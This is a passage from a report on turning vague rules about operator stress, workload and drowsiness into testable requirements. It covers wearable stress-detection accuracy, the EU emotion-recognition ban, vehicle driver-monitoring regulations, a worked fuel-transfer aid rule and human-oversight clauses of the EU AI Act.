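| Environmental stress | Situational system | Altitude, motion, glare, disorientation, temperature, lighting, noise, vibration |

These are mostly causes or conditions. Fear has its own heading, and high or low arousal is listed under motivation, so much of what Selye or Lazarus would have called stress appears elsewhere on the list.

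The separate headings suit an investigator, who has weeks to interview colleagues and reconstruct the pilot's previous 48 hours. A cockpit computer could measure the temperature and the noise, but it can't tell that the pilot is going through a divorce. The remedies also differ, because an overheated pilot needs cooler air and a sleepless one needs rest, and a system that takes over the steering provides neither.

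Life stress may well matter for safety. *Chronic stress as a factor in aircraft mishaps* describes a questionnaire study of naval aviators in which life changes and personal relationships were among the factors that distinguished pilots who were at fault in accidents from those who were not. This finding might help a squadron decide whom to talk to, but it doesn't establish when a machine should act.

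### Why the body's signals are ambiguous

Heart rate, skin conductance (which rises when people sweat) and the hormone cortisol all tend to change under stress, but they change for other reasons too.

In the recordings that Uendes and colleagues analysed, heart rates during the stressful tasks overlapped heavily with those during rest, walking and housework. The researchers trained their models on 55 features of the heartbeat and tested them on 26 people who were not in the training data. The better model caught 80% of the stressful segments but also flagged about half of the non-stressful ones. It did worst on walking, washing dishes and vacuuming, where it was right only 42% of the time. If a person were stressed 5% of the time, only about 8% of this model's alarms would be correct, by the same false-alarm calculation as for workload.

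Skin conductance responds to pleasant excitement as well as to stress. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (Tutunji, 2023) compared an exam week with an ordinary week for 83 students who wore wristbands. The students reported more stress and worse moods in the exam week. But their skin conductance responded less often that week and their maximum heart rate was lower, so a trigger that treated arousal as stress would have picked the ordinary week.

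From moment to moment, skin conductance rose with reported stress, but it also rose when students felt good. Tutunji suggests that exam weeks lowered arousal partly by making good moods rarer. But mood accounted for only about 7% of the fall in the size of the skin responses, so most of that fall remains unexplained.

Cortisol responds too slowly to serve as a trigger. Its level in saliva typically peaks 20 to 30 minutes after a stressful event begins, and by then most of the emergencies described earlier would be over. It also follows a daily cycle and rises with hard exercise.

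Some commercial devices deal with exercise by not measuring stress during it. The Garmin watch used in *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* gives a stress score only while the wearer is fairly still. This is sensible for a fitness watch, but a firefighter climbing a staircase would get no score.

### Stress can help one task and harm another

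Even a perfect stress meter wouldn't show whether somebody needed help. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two passages, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the passages were easy to tell apart, but a weaker shock worked best when they were hard to tell apart. Textbooks often present this as a law about stress in people, though an experiment on mice is weak evidence for one.

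J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that emotional arousal narrows the range of cues a person uses. At first the person drops irrelevant cues, which helps with the main task. With more arousal, the person starts to miss relevant ones.

On this account, a pilot fighting an engine fire might carry out a practised drill faster than usual but miss a radio call. A machine would help by monitoring the radio and the fuel and leaving the drill to the pilot. If it instead responded to stress by taking over the most important task, that could be the task the pilot was doing best.

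### Accuracy outside the laboratory

In *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026) reviewed 34 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, that tried to detect or predict stress and related states in daily life. They judged that 19 of the 34 might suffer from data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. This usually happens when the same person's data appears in both. The table shows some of the results.

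| People and length of data collection | Accuracy | Possible leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 1 day | 100% | Yes |
| 5 people, 8 days | 82% | Yes |
| 74 office workers, 4 weeks | 51% | None obvious |
| 212 clinical staff, 10 weeks | 66% | None obvious |
| 478 information workers, up to 8 weeks | 74% | None obvious |
| 757 information workers, 8 weeks | 85% | Yes |
| 1,002 office staff, 5 days | 42% | Yes |

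The percentages aren't strictly comparable. The 42% is for sorting stress into three levels, where random guessing would get about 33%, and the 74% is for a forecast made days ahead. Many of the studies also gave a whole day or shift a single label, which is no use to a machine that has to act within seconds.

The researchers' choices seem to affect reported accuracy greatly. The 1,002 office staff belong to a dataset called SWEET. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* reports that another team, using data from 240 people in SWEET, reached 98% accuracy, including on a three-level version of the task. Rule-makers who saw only one of these figures would form very different ideas of what the sensors can do, depending on which one they saw.

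The exam-week study shows how much accuracy depends on knowing the person. Its models classified each reading as coming from the exam week or the ordinary one, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Data | Accuracy when trained on the same person | Accuracy on a person not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mood questions | 67% | 54% |
| Wristband | 64% | 52% |
| Both | 70% | 58% |

For new people, the wristband alone did no better than chance. The personal models may look better than they are, because they were trained on other readings from the same two weeks. They could have learned anything that differed between the weeks, such as the weather.

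Accuracy drops similarly in more controlled experiments. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) reports over 99% accuracy on WESAD, a widely used laboratory dataset, when the training set included data from the test subject, but between 55% and 83% when it didn't. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025) tested 24 people with heart, skin and gas sensors. Average accuracy on people not in the training data was 65%, ranging from 39% for one person to 94% for another. An employer who bought such a system wouldn't know in advance which operators it would misjudge most often.

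*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of a watch's stress scores with people's own reports, and the most discouraging. Students wore a Garmin watch for three months and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" four times a day. Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, each extra point on the seven-point rating scale went with an increase of only half a point on the watch's scale of 0 to 100. For many students, the watch's score fell as their reported stress rose. The time of day predicted the watch's score far better than reported stress did.

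The students' answers are an imperfect standard too, so this doesn't prove that the watch is wrong. In 45% of the self-reports in the exam-week study, students said they felt relaxed during exams or stressed without them. The watch and the questionnaire may be measuring different things that are both called "stress".

### "The system may take over when the operator is stressed"

To use this rule, a designer would first have to choose a meaning of stress. If stress is a demand, the rule should name the demand. If it is a bodily response, climbing stairs or getting good news will also trigger the rule. If it is an appraisal, somebody has to ask the operator for it, which adds to the operator's work.

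Suppose a future sensor solved all this and measured stress perfectly. The rule would still fail in at least two situations.

An operator can be stressed and still perform well. In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, later said that his pulse shot up and his attention narrowed. He landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. A system designed to take over when it detected stress could have intervened when his judgement mattered most.

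An operator may also be calm because they haven't noticed a danger. Gawron describes an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, France, in January 1992. The crew had set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two looked very similar on the display. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees would have meant only about 800 feet per minute. The crew didn't recognise the problem in time, and 87 people died. Pilots who believe they are descending normally have no reason to feel stressed. This almost follows from Lazarus and Folkman's definition of stress, since people can't appraise a threat they don't know about.

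The rule can also give a machine more authority when the machine caused the stress. The pilots at Nagoya were presumably under great stress while the autopilot trimmed the aircraft against them, and this rule would have given the autopilot more authority. Losing control to a machine might also be stressful, so a stress trigger could keep itself switched on, whereas a workload trigger tends to switch off because the takeover makes the person's job easier.

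### Consent and the EU's ban

A stress trigger also requires an employer to monitor its workers' bodies. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, including heartbeats, brain activity, voice and typing. They interpret "workplace" to include cars and temporary sites. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

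Applying the ban to stress again raises the problem of definition, because stress may not count as an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include anger and shame but not stress, and it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a tired pilot to prevent an accident. A manufacturer might argue, following Selye, that stress is also a physical state. The Commission's guidelines leave little room for this argument, since they state that the safety and medical exception does not allow general monitoring of stress levels at work, or systems for detecting burnout or depression.

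The Commission does accept a narrower use. An employer may measure anxiety through stress levels if high stress or poor concentration would pose a specific danger, for example to somebody working with dangerous machines or chemicals. Several conditions apply:

- The purpose must be to protect life or health, and not property.
- The monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers.
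- The employer must consider whether something less intrusive would work.
- The employer may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.
- The employer must consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it, and data protection law still applies.

Systems that qualify for the exception still count as high-risk under the Act, which brings further duties.

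A takeover rule for pilots or crane operators could meet the condition about life and health, but necessity is harder to show. A detector that flags half of all calm moments is hard to justify as necessary. So is a sensor on the body if an external event could trigger the same help. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work.

The restriction on other uses applies to the log that every operating rule needs. An inspector has to see the stress readings in the log to check why the machine took over, but a manager who sees them is not allowed to use them in the operator's annual review. The rule should therefore state who can open the log.

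The Commission's guidelines also mention workers' consent under data protection law, but European data protection authorities have long doubted that employees can freely refuse an employer. The rule's default makes this worse. If an operator declines to wear the sensor, the machine has no reading and must treat them either as calm, which denies them the help, or as stressed, which takes away the controls because they refused.

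## Measurable substitutes and how to write the rule

Regulators have had to write rules about tired, distracted and overworked people while researchers still disagree about what those words mean. The three driving rules below use a proxy, something observable that stands in for the mental state. The rule for aircraft crews relies on trained judgement instead.

| Mental state | What the rule uses in its place | Main threshold |
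|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driver | Steering and position in the lane, checked in trials against sleepiness ratings | A warning by level 8 on a nine-level scale |
| Distracted driver | Where the driver looks, and for how long | 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more |
| Driver ready to take over an automated car | Presence in the seat, a fastened belt and signs such as blinking | At least ten seconds before the car begins to stop |
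| Overworked airliner crew | Pilots' and officials' assessment of a list of duties | None |

### Drowsiness and the 40% pass mark

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers drowsiness warnings in cars, vans, buses and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. Its threshold comes from the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At level 7 a person is sleepy but makes no effort to stay awake, and at level 8 the person makes some effort. The vehicle must warn the driver by level 8 and may do so at level 7.

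The car monitors the driving for signs of sleepiness, such as fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, or more wandering within the lane. Manufacturers use the rating scale only in trials, to check whether those signs coincide with sleepiness. At least ten people drive on a road or in a simulator and rate themselves about every five minutes once they begin to feel sleepy. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. If a driver's rating rises to 8 or more without a warning, that normally counts as a miss.

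The system passes if it catches more than 40% of drowsy episodes, averaged over the participants, or 35% in trials on an open road. An approved system can therefore miss more than half of the episodes. Manufacturers may instead meet a second criterion, which accounts for variation between people. Unlike level 8, which describes how sleepy the driver is, the 40% figure reflects what manufacturers could achieve. The Commission explains that it wanted a "realistic and attainable" standard because the measurement is indirect, drowsiness affects people differently and the technology was immature.

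Ten people is also a very small sample. If each has one drowsy episode, a system passes by catching five of the ten. A system that catches only a quarter of episodes in the long run would still pass about 8% of such trials.

The pass mark doesn't limit false alarms. A device that chimed every five minutes, whatever the driver was doing, would catch every episode. Inspectors could presumably reject it under a general clause that requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but that clause sets no numerical limit. The regulation also allows drivers to switch off the warnings.

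Steering is a reasonable proxy because bad steering is itself dangerous. But it misses sleepy drivers who still steer well, and it works poorly in towns, where drivers are constantly turning anyway. Better detection than the law requires seems possible. The testing company Applus+ Idiada reported a 94% detection rate in 35 tests, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. It is less clear whether the warnings prevent crashes. *Fatigue in road traffic*, by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes new vehicle technologies against fatigue as promising but their overall effects as still unknown.

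### Distraction and the 3.5-second glance

The EU's proxy for distraction is how long the driver looks at a defined zone, and an inspector can check this time with a stopwatch. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) define the zone as the area more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, excluding the windscreen, the windows and a margin around them. It typically includes the driver's lap and the footwell. The car must warn a driver who looks there for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

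A car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, and 126 metres at 130 km/h. Just below 50 km/h, where the six-second limit applies, it can travel about 83 metres before the warning.

The research points to a stricter limit. Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for the Commission in *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*. They cite a study of 100 cars in everyday use, which estimated that the risk of a crash or near-crash doubles when drivers look away for more than two seconds in a six-second period. Some of the companies and other parties they consulted said that two seconds was too difficult to achieve soon and proposed 3.5 to 5 seconds, plus 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions, but supplied no studies to justify the longer limit. The final rule uses 3.5 and 1.5 seconds. The evidence supports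 having a limit, but the number chosen seems to be a concession to the available technology.

The choice of zone is better supported. The two-second finding is based on people using phones or in-car devices, according to the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*. These people usually look down, so they lose sight of the road even at the edge of their vision. A driver looking sideways may still see the road ahead and think a warning is wrong. Drivers who get too many wrong warnings may turn the system off.

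The zone doesn't cover a phone held up in front of the windscreen, or a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The timer can also miss repeated glances. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for three seconds, at the road for one, and then at the phone again. The driver spends 75% of the time looking at the phone but may never get a warning. Manufacturers must keep the timer running through very short glances away from the zone, but they choose the cutoff, which can be as low as 0.05 seconds.

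Laxton and colleagues describe a research system that would catch this driver. It gives the driver a two-second allowance that runs down while the driver looks away from the road and builds up again when the driver looks back. They warn that any fixed limit could change how people drive, because some drivers may assume it is safe to look away until the warning sounds.

The official test needs only one driver, who stares at a series of points, such as each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, at two speeds. A system fails if it misses the same point at the same speed three times, once in the first test and twice in retests. Unless the manufacturer agrees otherwise, the test driver wears no glasses or hat and has no facial hair. This makes the test easy to repeat, but drivers with beards or glasses have to rely on the manufacturer's own trials for evidence that the system works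 for them.

These proxies are spreading beyond Europe. In March 2026, the UN adopted Regulations 182 and 183, which it based on the EU's texts (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

### Ten seconds to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the lane-keeping rule described earlier, lets drivers look away and normally gives them at least ten seconds to answer a takeover request before the car begins to stop. The car must make the request more insistent within four seconds. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

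If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal target maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

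The car must also continuously check that the driver could respond. It prompts the driver to take over if they unbuckle the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, prompts them to take over.

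If a driver passes out just after giving these signs, the car could take 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds to begin stopping. At 130 km/h it would travel almost two kilometres in that time, though it would still be driving itself.

These checks can detect an empty seat or a sleeping driver. They reveal much less about whether the driver understands the traffic, since somebody absorbed in a film also blinks and moves. Ten seconds also won't be enough for every driver. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Under the regulation's default, the car keeps driving and then stops if the driver doesn't respond in time. The exact number therefore matters less than it would if the system switched off after ten seconds, although stopping on a motorway has its own dangers.

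### Aircraft crews and the missing number

US regulators decide how many pilots a large aircraft needs without setting a workload limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1523 Minimum flight crew* (2014) requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on each member, how easily the crew can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft is approved for.

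The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* breaks the work into six functions:

- controlling the flight path
- avoiding collisions
- navigating
- communicating
- operating and monitoring the engines and systems
- making command decisions

It also lists factors that affect workload, including how much concentrated effort the work takes, how long that effort lasts and what happens if one pilot is incapacitated. It doesn't explain how to add these up. The FAA advisory circular *AC 25.1523-1* (1993) describes evaluating workload as "far less straightforward" than checking the controls, and says workload is usually the main factor in deciding crew size.

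Manufacturers often assess a new aircraft by comparing it with an older one that has a good service record. Pilots then fly the new one through normal and emergency scenarios and report whether they could manage. This covers command decisions and other mental work that a count of button presses would miss. But test pilots may cope better than ordinary crews, and the comparison carries over any problem that the older aircraft had, as with the US Army's tank models.

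Judgement is workable here because the authorities have months to decide before the aircraft enters service, whereas an adaptive aid has only seconds.

### Converting one sentence

Suppose a manufacturer of a small, single-pilot, twin-engine aircraft receives this requirement: "The aid may act without permission when the pilot is under high workload." The aircraft and all its numbers are invented.

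First, the designer has to decide what the aid may do, since "act" could mean anything from changing a radio frequency to landing the aircraft. Balancing the fuel between the two wing tanks is a good candidate because it's a routine job that a busy pilot may forget, it isn't usually urgent, and the pilot can reverse it by pumping the fuel back.

Correcting a fuel imbalance can still go badly wrong if there is a leak. In August 2001 the crew of an Air Transat Airbus A330 over the Atlantic responded to an imbalance by letting the fuller side feed both engines. One engine's fuel line was leaking, so they lost fuel from the fuller side as well. Both engines stopped, and the crew glided to the Azores. The rule therefore needs a check for leaks. If the fuel burned plus the fuel left is much less than the fuel at take-off, some of it has leaked.

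Next, the designer replaces "high workload" with conditions the aircraft can detect. The most useful one is that the job isn't getting done. If the tanks have been out of balance for a minute and the pilot hasn't touched the fuel panel, the pilot may need help, whatever the reason. To keep some connection to workload, the rule can also require that the pilot be flying by hand or have at least two other alerts waiting.

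This proxy misclassifies pilots in both directions. A relaxed pilot who is flying by hand for pleasure counts as busy, while a pilot struggling with a navigation problem counts as free if the autopilot is on and there are no alerts.

The aid also needs separate conditions for starting and stopping, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. It can start when the tanks differ by more than 150 kg and stop when they differ by 50 kg. Moving 50 kg is enough, because each kilogram moved from the fuller tank to the other reduces the difference by 2 kg. The aid shouldn't stop just because the pilot becomes less busy halfway through, since that would leave the transfer unfinished.

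The original sentence lets the aid act without permission, but the aid can still announce what it is about to do. If the imbalance grows by 2 kg a minute, waiting 20 seconds adds less than a kilogram. Twenty seconds is ample time for a pilot who needs five or six seconds to respond, and for many slower pilots.

The aid can treat the pilot's silence as agreement because a needless transfer does little harm. If the pilot stops the pump, the aid must not start it again a moment later. But the pilot may then forget that the job is now manual, as the B-1A's pilot did, so the aid should sound a reminder if the imbalance grows.

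The log has to cover the times the aid did nothing as well as the times it acted. Otherwise an inspector could find needless transfers but not missed ones.

Finally, the manufacturer tests the rule in simulation. Pilots fly ordinary and difficult trips, and instructors judge from recordings when the pilots needed help, without seeing what the aid did. An activation is missed if the instructors thought the pilot needed help but the aid did not activate, and needless if the aid announced a transfer that the instructors thought unnecessary. The manufacturer should count needless activations per hour of ordinary flying.

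Leaks need a separate test, which a computer can run thousands of times without a pilot. If the aid starts no transfers in 3,000 simulated leaks, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it would start one in less than about 0.1% of leaks, provided the simulations resemble real leaks.

### The finished rule

1. The aid may pump fuel from the fuller wing tank to the emptier one. It may not operate any other control.
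2. The aid may announce a transfer only if all these conditions hold:
   - The pilot has set the aid to automatic.
   - The tanks have differed by more than 150 kg for 60 seconds.
   - The pilot has not touched the fuel panel during those 60 seconds.
   - The pilot is flying by hand, or at least two other alerts are waiting for acknowledgement.
   - The aircraft is more than 1,500 feet above the ground.
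   - Both fuel gauges are working.
   - The fuel burned plus the fuel left is within 40 kg of the fuel at take-off.
   - At least ten minutes have passed since the last transfer ended.
3. The aid announces the transfer by voice and on the display, then waits 20 seconds.
4. If the pilot presses the cancel button on the control wheel or touches the fuel panel during the wait, the transfer does not start. If the pilot does nothing, it starts.
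5. The transfer ends when the difference falls to 50 kg, when the aid has moved 60 kg, or when the height, gauge or fuel-total condition no longer holds. The aid then announces the remaining difference.
6. The pilot can stop a transfer at any time with the same button or the fuel panel. The pump stops within one second, and the fuel stays where it is.
7. After the pilot cancels or stops a transfer, the aid switches to manual until the pilot selects automatic again. The display shows "FUEL MANUAL", and a chime sounds if the difference exceeds 200 kg.
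8. The recorder stores the time and all the readings for each announcement, the pilot's response, the amount moved and the reason the transfer ended. If the tanks differ by more than 150 kg for 60 seconds and the aid makes no announcement, the recorder stores which condition prevented it.
9. In simulator trials, the aid may miss at most 10% of the cases in which instructors judge help necessary, and may make at most one needless announcement per 20 hours of ordinary flying. It may start no transfer in 3,000 simulated leaks that have already lost more than 40 kg.

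### What precision costs

The original sentence had 13 words, and the finished rule is more than 20 times as long. An inspector can test nearly all of it, but the aid can still seem inconsistent to the pilot. Clause 2 contains nine yes-or-no conditions, counting hand-flying and the waiting alerts separately, and the aid makes an announcement in only three of the 512 possible combinations. A pilot might see the same imbalance on two flights and get help on only one, because the other flight had one alert waiting instead of two.

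That is a safety problem because, as Billings argued, pilots can't monitor automation they can't predict. If the aid's normal behaviour is too complicated to remember, the pilot can't learn anything from its silence. The display could show which condition is keeping the aid silent, but that would give a busy pilot one more thing to read.

It may be better to delete the condition about hand-flying and alerts. The transfer is small and reversible, and the pilot has a minute to do the job and 20 seconds to refuse help, so it isn't obvious why the pilot must also be busy. Without that condition, the pilot only has to remember that the system normally offers to fix a fuel imbalance that has been ignored for a minute. The argument for keeping it is that pilots who always get help may stop paying attention to the fuel. I expect many rules about workload to raise the same choice, since a help function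 that is safe enough for an overloaded pilot is often safe enough for anyone.

People can also follow a precise rule while defeating its purpose. A pilot who finds the announcements annoying could tap the fuel panel every 50 seconds to restart the timer without balancing the tanks. A driver can look up from a phone every three seconds, and a manufacturer can tune a camera to the points in the official test. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Steering may be a good sign of sleepiness until manufacturers design lane-keeping systems that smooth out the driver's mistakes.

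Leaving a term to trained judgement avoids some of these problems. An experienced official can reject the drowsiness alarm that chimes every five minutes, even though it meets the pass mark, and can consider a danger that the rule's writers didn't foresee. But two officials may disagree, and a manufacturer can't be sure in advance what they will accept.

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than vague standards but less work to apply. Precision is therefore most useful when the same situation comes up often. A fuel aid may check its conditions every second on thousands of flights, but the authorities decide an aircraft's crew size only occasionally. Conventional software also can't exercise judgement about a vague term. If its rule uses the term "high workload", a programmer has to choose a number, probably with less scrutiny than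 a regulator would get.

A rule can also control fairly tightly how people make judgements. The EU's drowsiness regulation lets manufacturers replace drivers' own ratings with those of sleep experts who watch videos of the drivers. It requires at least three experts, each of whom must first score at least 0.70 for agreement with the correct ratings on a training video. They must not discuss the case with each other before they finish. The instructors who judge the fuel aid could work under the same conditions. "Help was necessary" would still have no exact definition, but an inspector could check how closely the instructors agreed.

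## Applying the rules to AI systems and software agents

An AI system that ranks job applicants or writes software is harder to oversee than the fuel aid, which does one job for a pilot who understands fuel. The AI system produces many kinds of output, and the overseer may not know how it arrived at them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to write oversight rules for such systems. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes hiring and credit-scoring software and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

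### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Neither word sets a standard that an inspector can measure. Paragraph 4 is more specific and lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The two right-hand columns of the table are not part of the Act.

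| Clause | What the Act requires | Testable as written? | Further rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Partly | A list of known weaknesses and of readings that count as anomalies |
| 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | No | A test with planted errors and a pass mark |
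| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Partly | Sample outputs with agreed meanings |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Mostly | A time limit, and a list of outputs that nobody can reverse |
| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop, but not the safe state | A definition of the safe state for each stage of the work |
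| 5 | At least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | Mostly | A definition of "separately" |

Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks job applicants. For clauses 4(a) and 4(c), the provider could list the software's known weaknesses, such as poor results for people with career breaks, and test whether recruiters recognise them in sample rankings, although someone must still choose the questions and the pass mark. A recruiter who thinks a score of 80 means the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well has misread the output.

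Clause 4(b) requires only awareness of over-reliance. A recruiter who can pass a quiz on the subject may still approve rankings without reading them. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a more practical check called a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its users notice them.

If a recruiter catches 17 of 20 planted errors, the score is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. People who see an error in every fifth case may also stay more alert than in ordinary work. Planting one error per 100 cases would be more realistic, but the recruiter would have to review 2,000 cases to see 20 errors. The system must also remove each planted error before a real applicant loses an interview because of it.

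"Disregard", "override" and "reverse" in clause 4(d) describe different actions. The recruiter disregards a ranking by choosing candidates without it, and overrides it by moving a rejected applicant onto the shortlist. Reversing it means undoing something that has already taken effect, such as a rejection email. An inspector can try all three, but the system cannot reverse a rejection once the applicant has accepted another job. The provider therefore has to state how long each output stays reversible.

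A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the EU AI Act, says that systems should include mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Article 14 gives overseers the power to intervene but doesn't name the conditions for using it.

A stop button is easy to test, but the safe state in clause 4(e) depends on the product. Pausing the hiring software for an hour does little harm. A smart insulin pump, one of AESIA's running examples, could endanger a patient if it stopped. Its safe state might be to deliver a low, fixed dose that a doctor has set in advance.

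Paragraph 5 comes closest to an operating rule, since a log can show whether two people confirmed a match before anyone acted. It is harder to establish whether they did so separately. If each reviewer independently accepts 10% of false matches, both will accept about 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, both could accept close to 10%. The paragraph allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when requiring two reviewers is disproportionate under EU or national law.

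### Application dates and missing standards

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

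The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. The first of these standards covers quality management and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The oversight standard is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment in August, and the comment period ended on 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). The headings in DIN's contents list cover many of the gaps in Article 14. They include a reaction timeframe, testing for automation bias, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. One heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect some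 systems to act too fast for anyone to step in. Another is "Overload and conflict", which brings back the problem of deciding when an overseer is overloaded.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Article 14 concentrates on what the system must make possible. Sterz and colleagues (2024) focus on the human overseer, who they argue is effective if and only if four conditions hold, as summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The table adds a case from earlier in the report and a possible test.

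| Condition | Meaning | Where it was missing | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer has the means to reduce the risk | At Nagoya, the autopilot worked against the pilot's push | Try the override in every mode |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it | The B-1A's pilot had lost track of the fuel setting | Plant errors and count how many the overseer catches |
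| Self-control | The overseer is in charge of their own actions, and not drunk or exhausted | Tired volunteers failed to switch on the automation | Check shift lengths and breaks |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer is motivated to do the job properly | A pilot taps the fuel panel only to silence the aid | Check quotas and bonuses |

"If and only if" is a strong claim because doing well on three conditions can't make up for failing the fourth. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time.

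Clauses 4(d) and 4(e) of Article 14 deal with causal power, and 4(a) and 4(c) with epistemic access. None of the five clauses in 4 deals with motivation. An inspector can't detect a person's intentions directly but can look for working conditions that undermine them, such as paying reviewers by the case, which rewards them for reading quickly.

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. Some also liked picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may help motivation but seems a poor way to find the worst errors.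 A rule requiring a human to review every output could therefore weaken the motivation that reviewers need to do the job well.

### The Dagstuhl framework

Researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields discussed these problems in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The resulting framework, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), separates a task from its oversight. In the paper's example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. The task layer contains the tool, the radiologists who use it and the hospital's procedures. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for declining performance, and the time and software they have for this work.

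Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and may lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The division helps in applying Article 14, because one radiologist can correct a wrong report but can't see that the tool has been getting worse for women over six months. A specification should name a person for each kind of oversight.

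They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- Handover: people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- Error detection: people find bad outputs and decide whether to override them.
- Synergy: people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, until the pair does better than either the person or the AI would alone.

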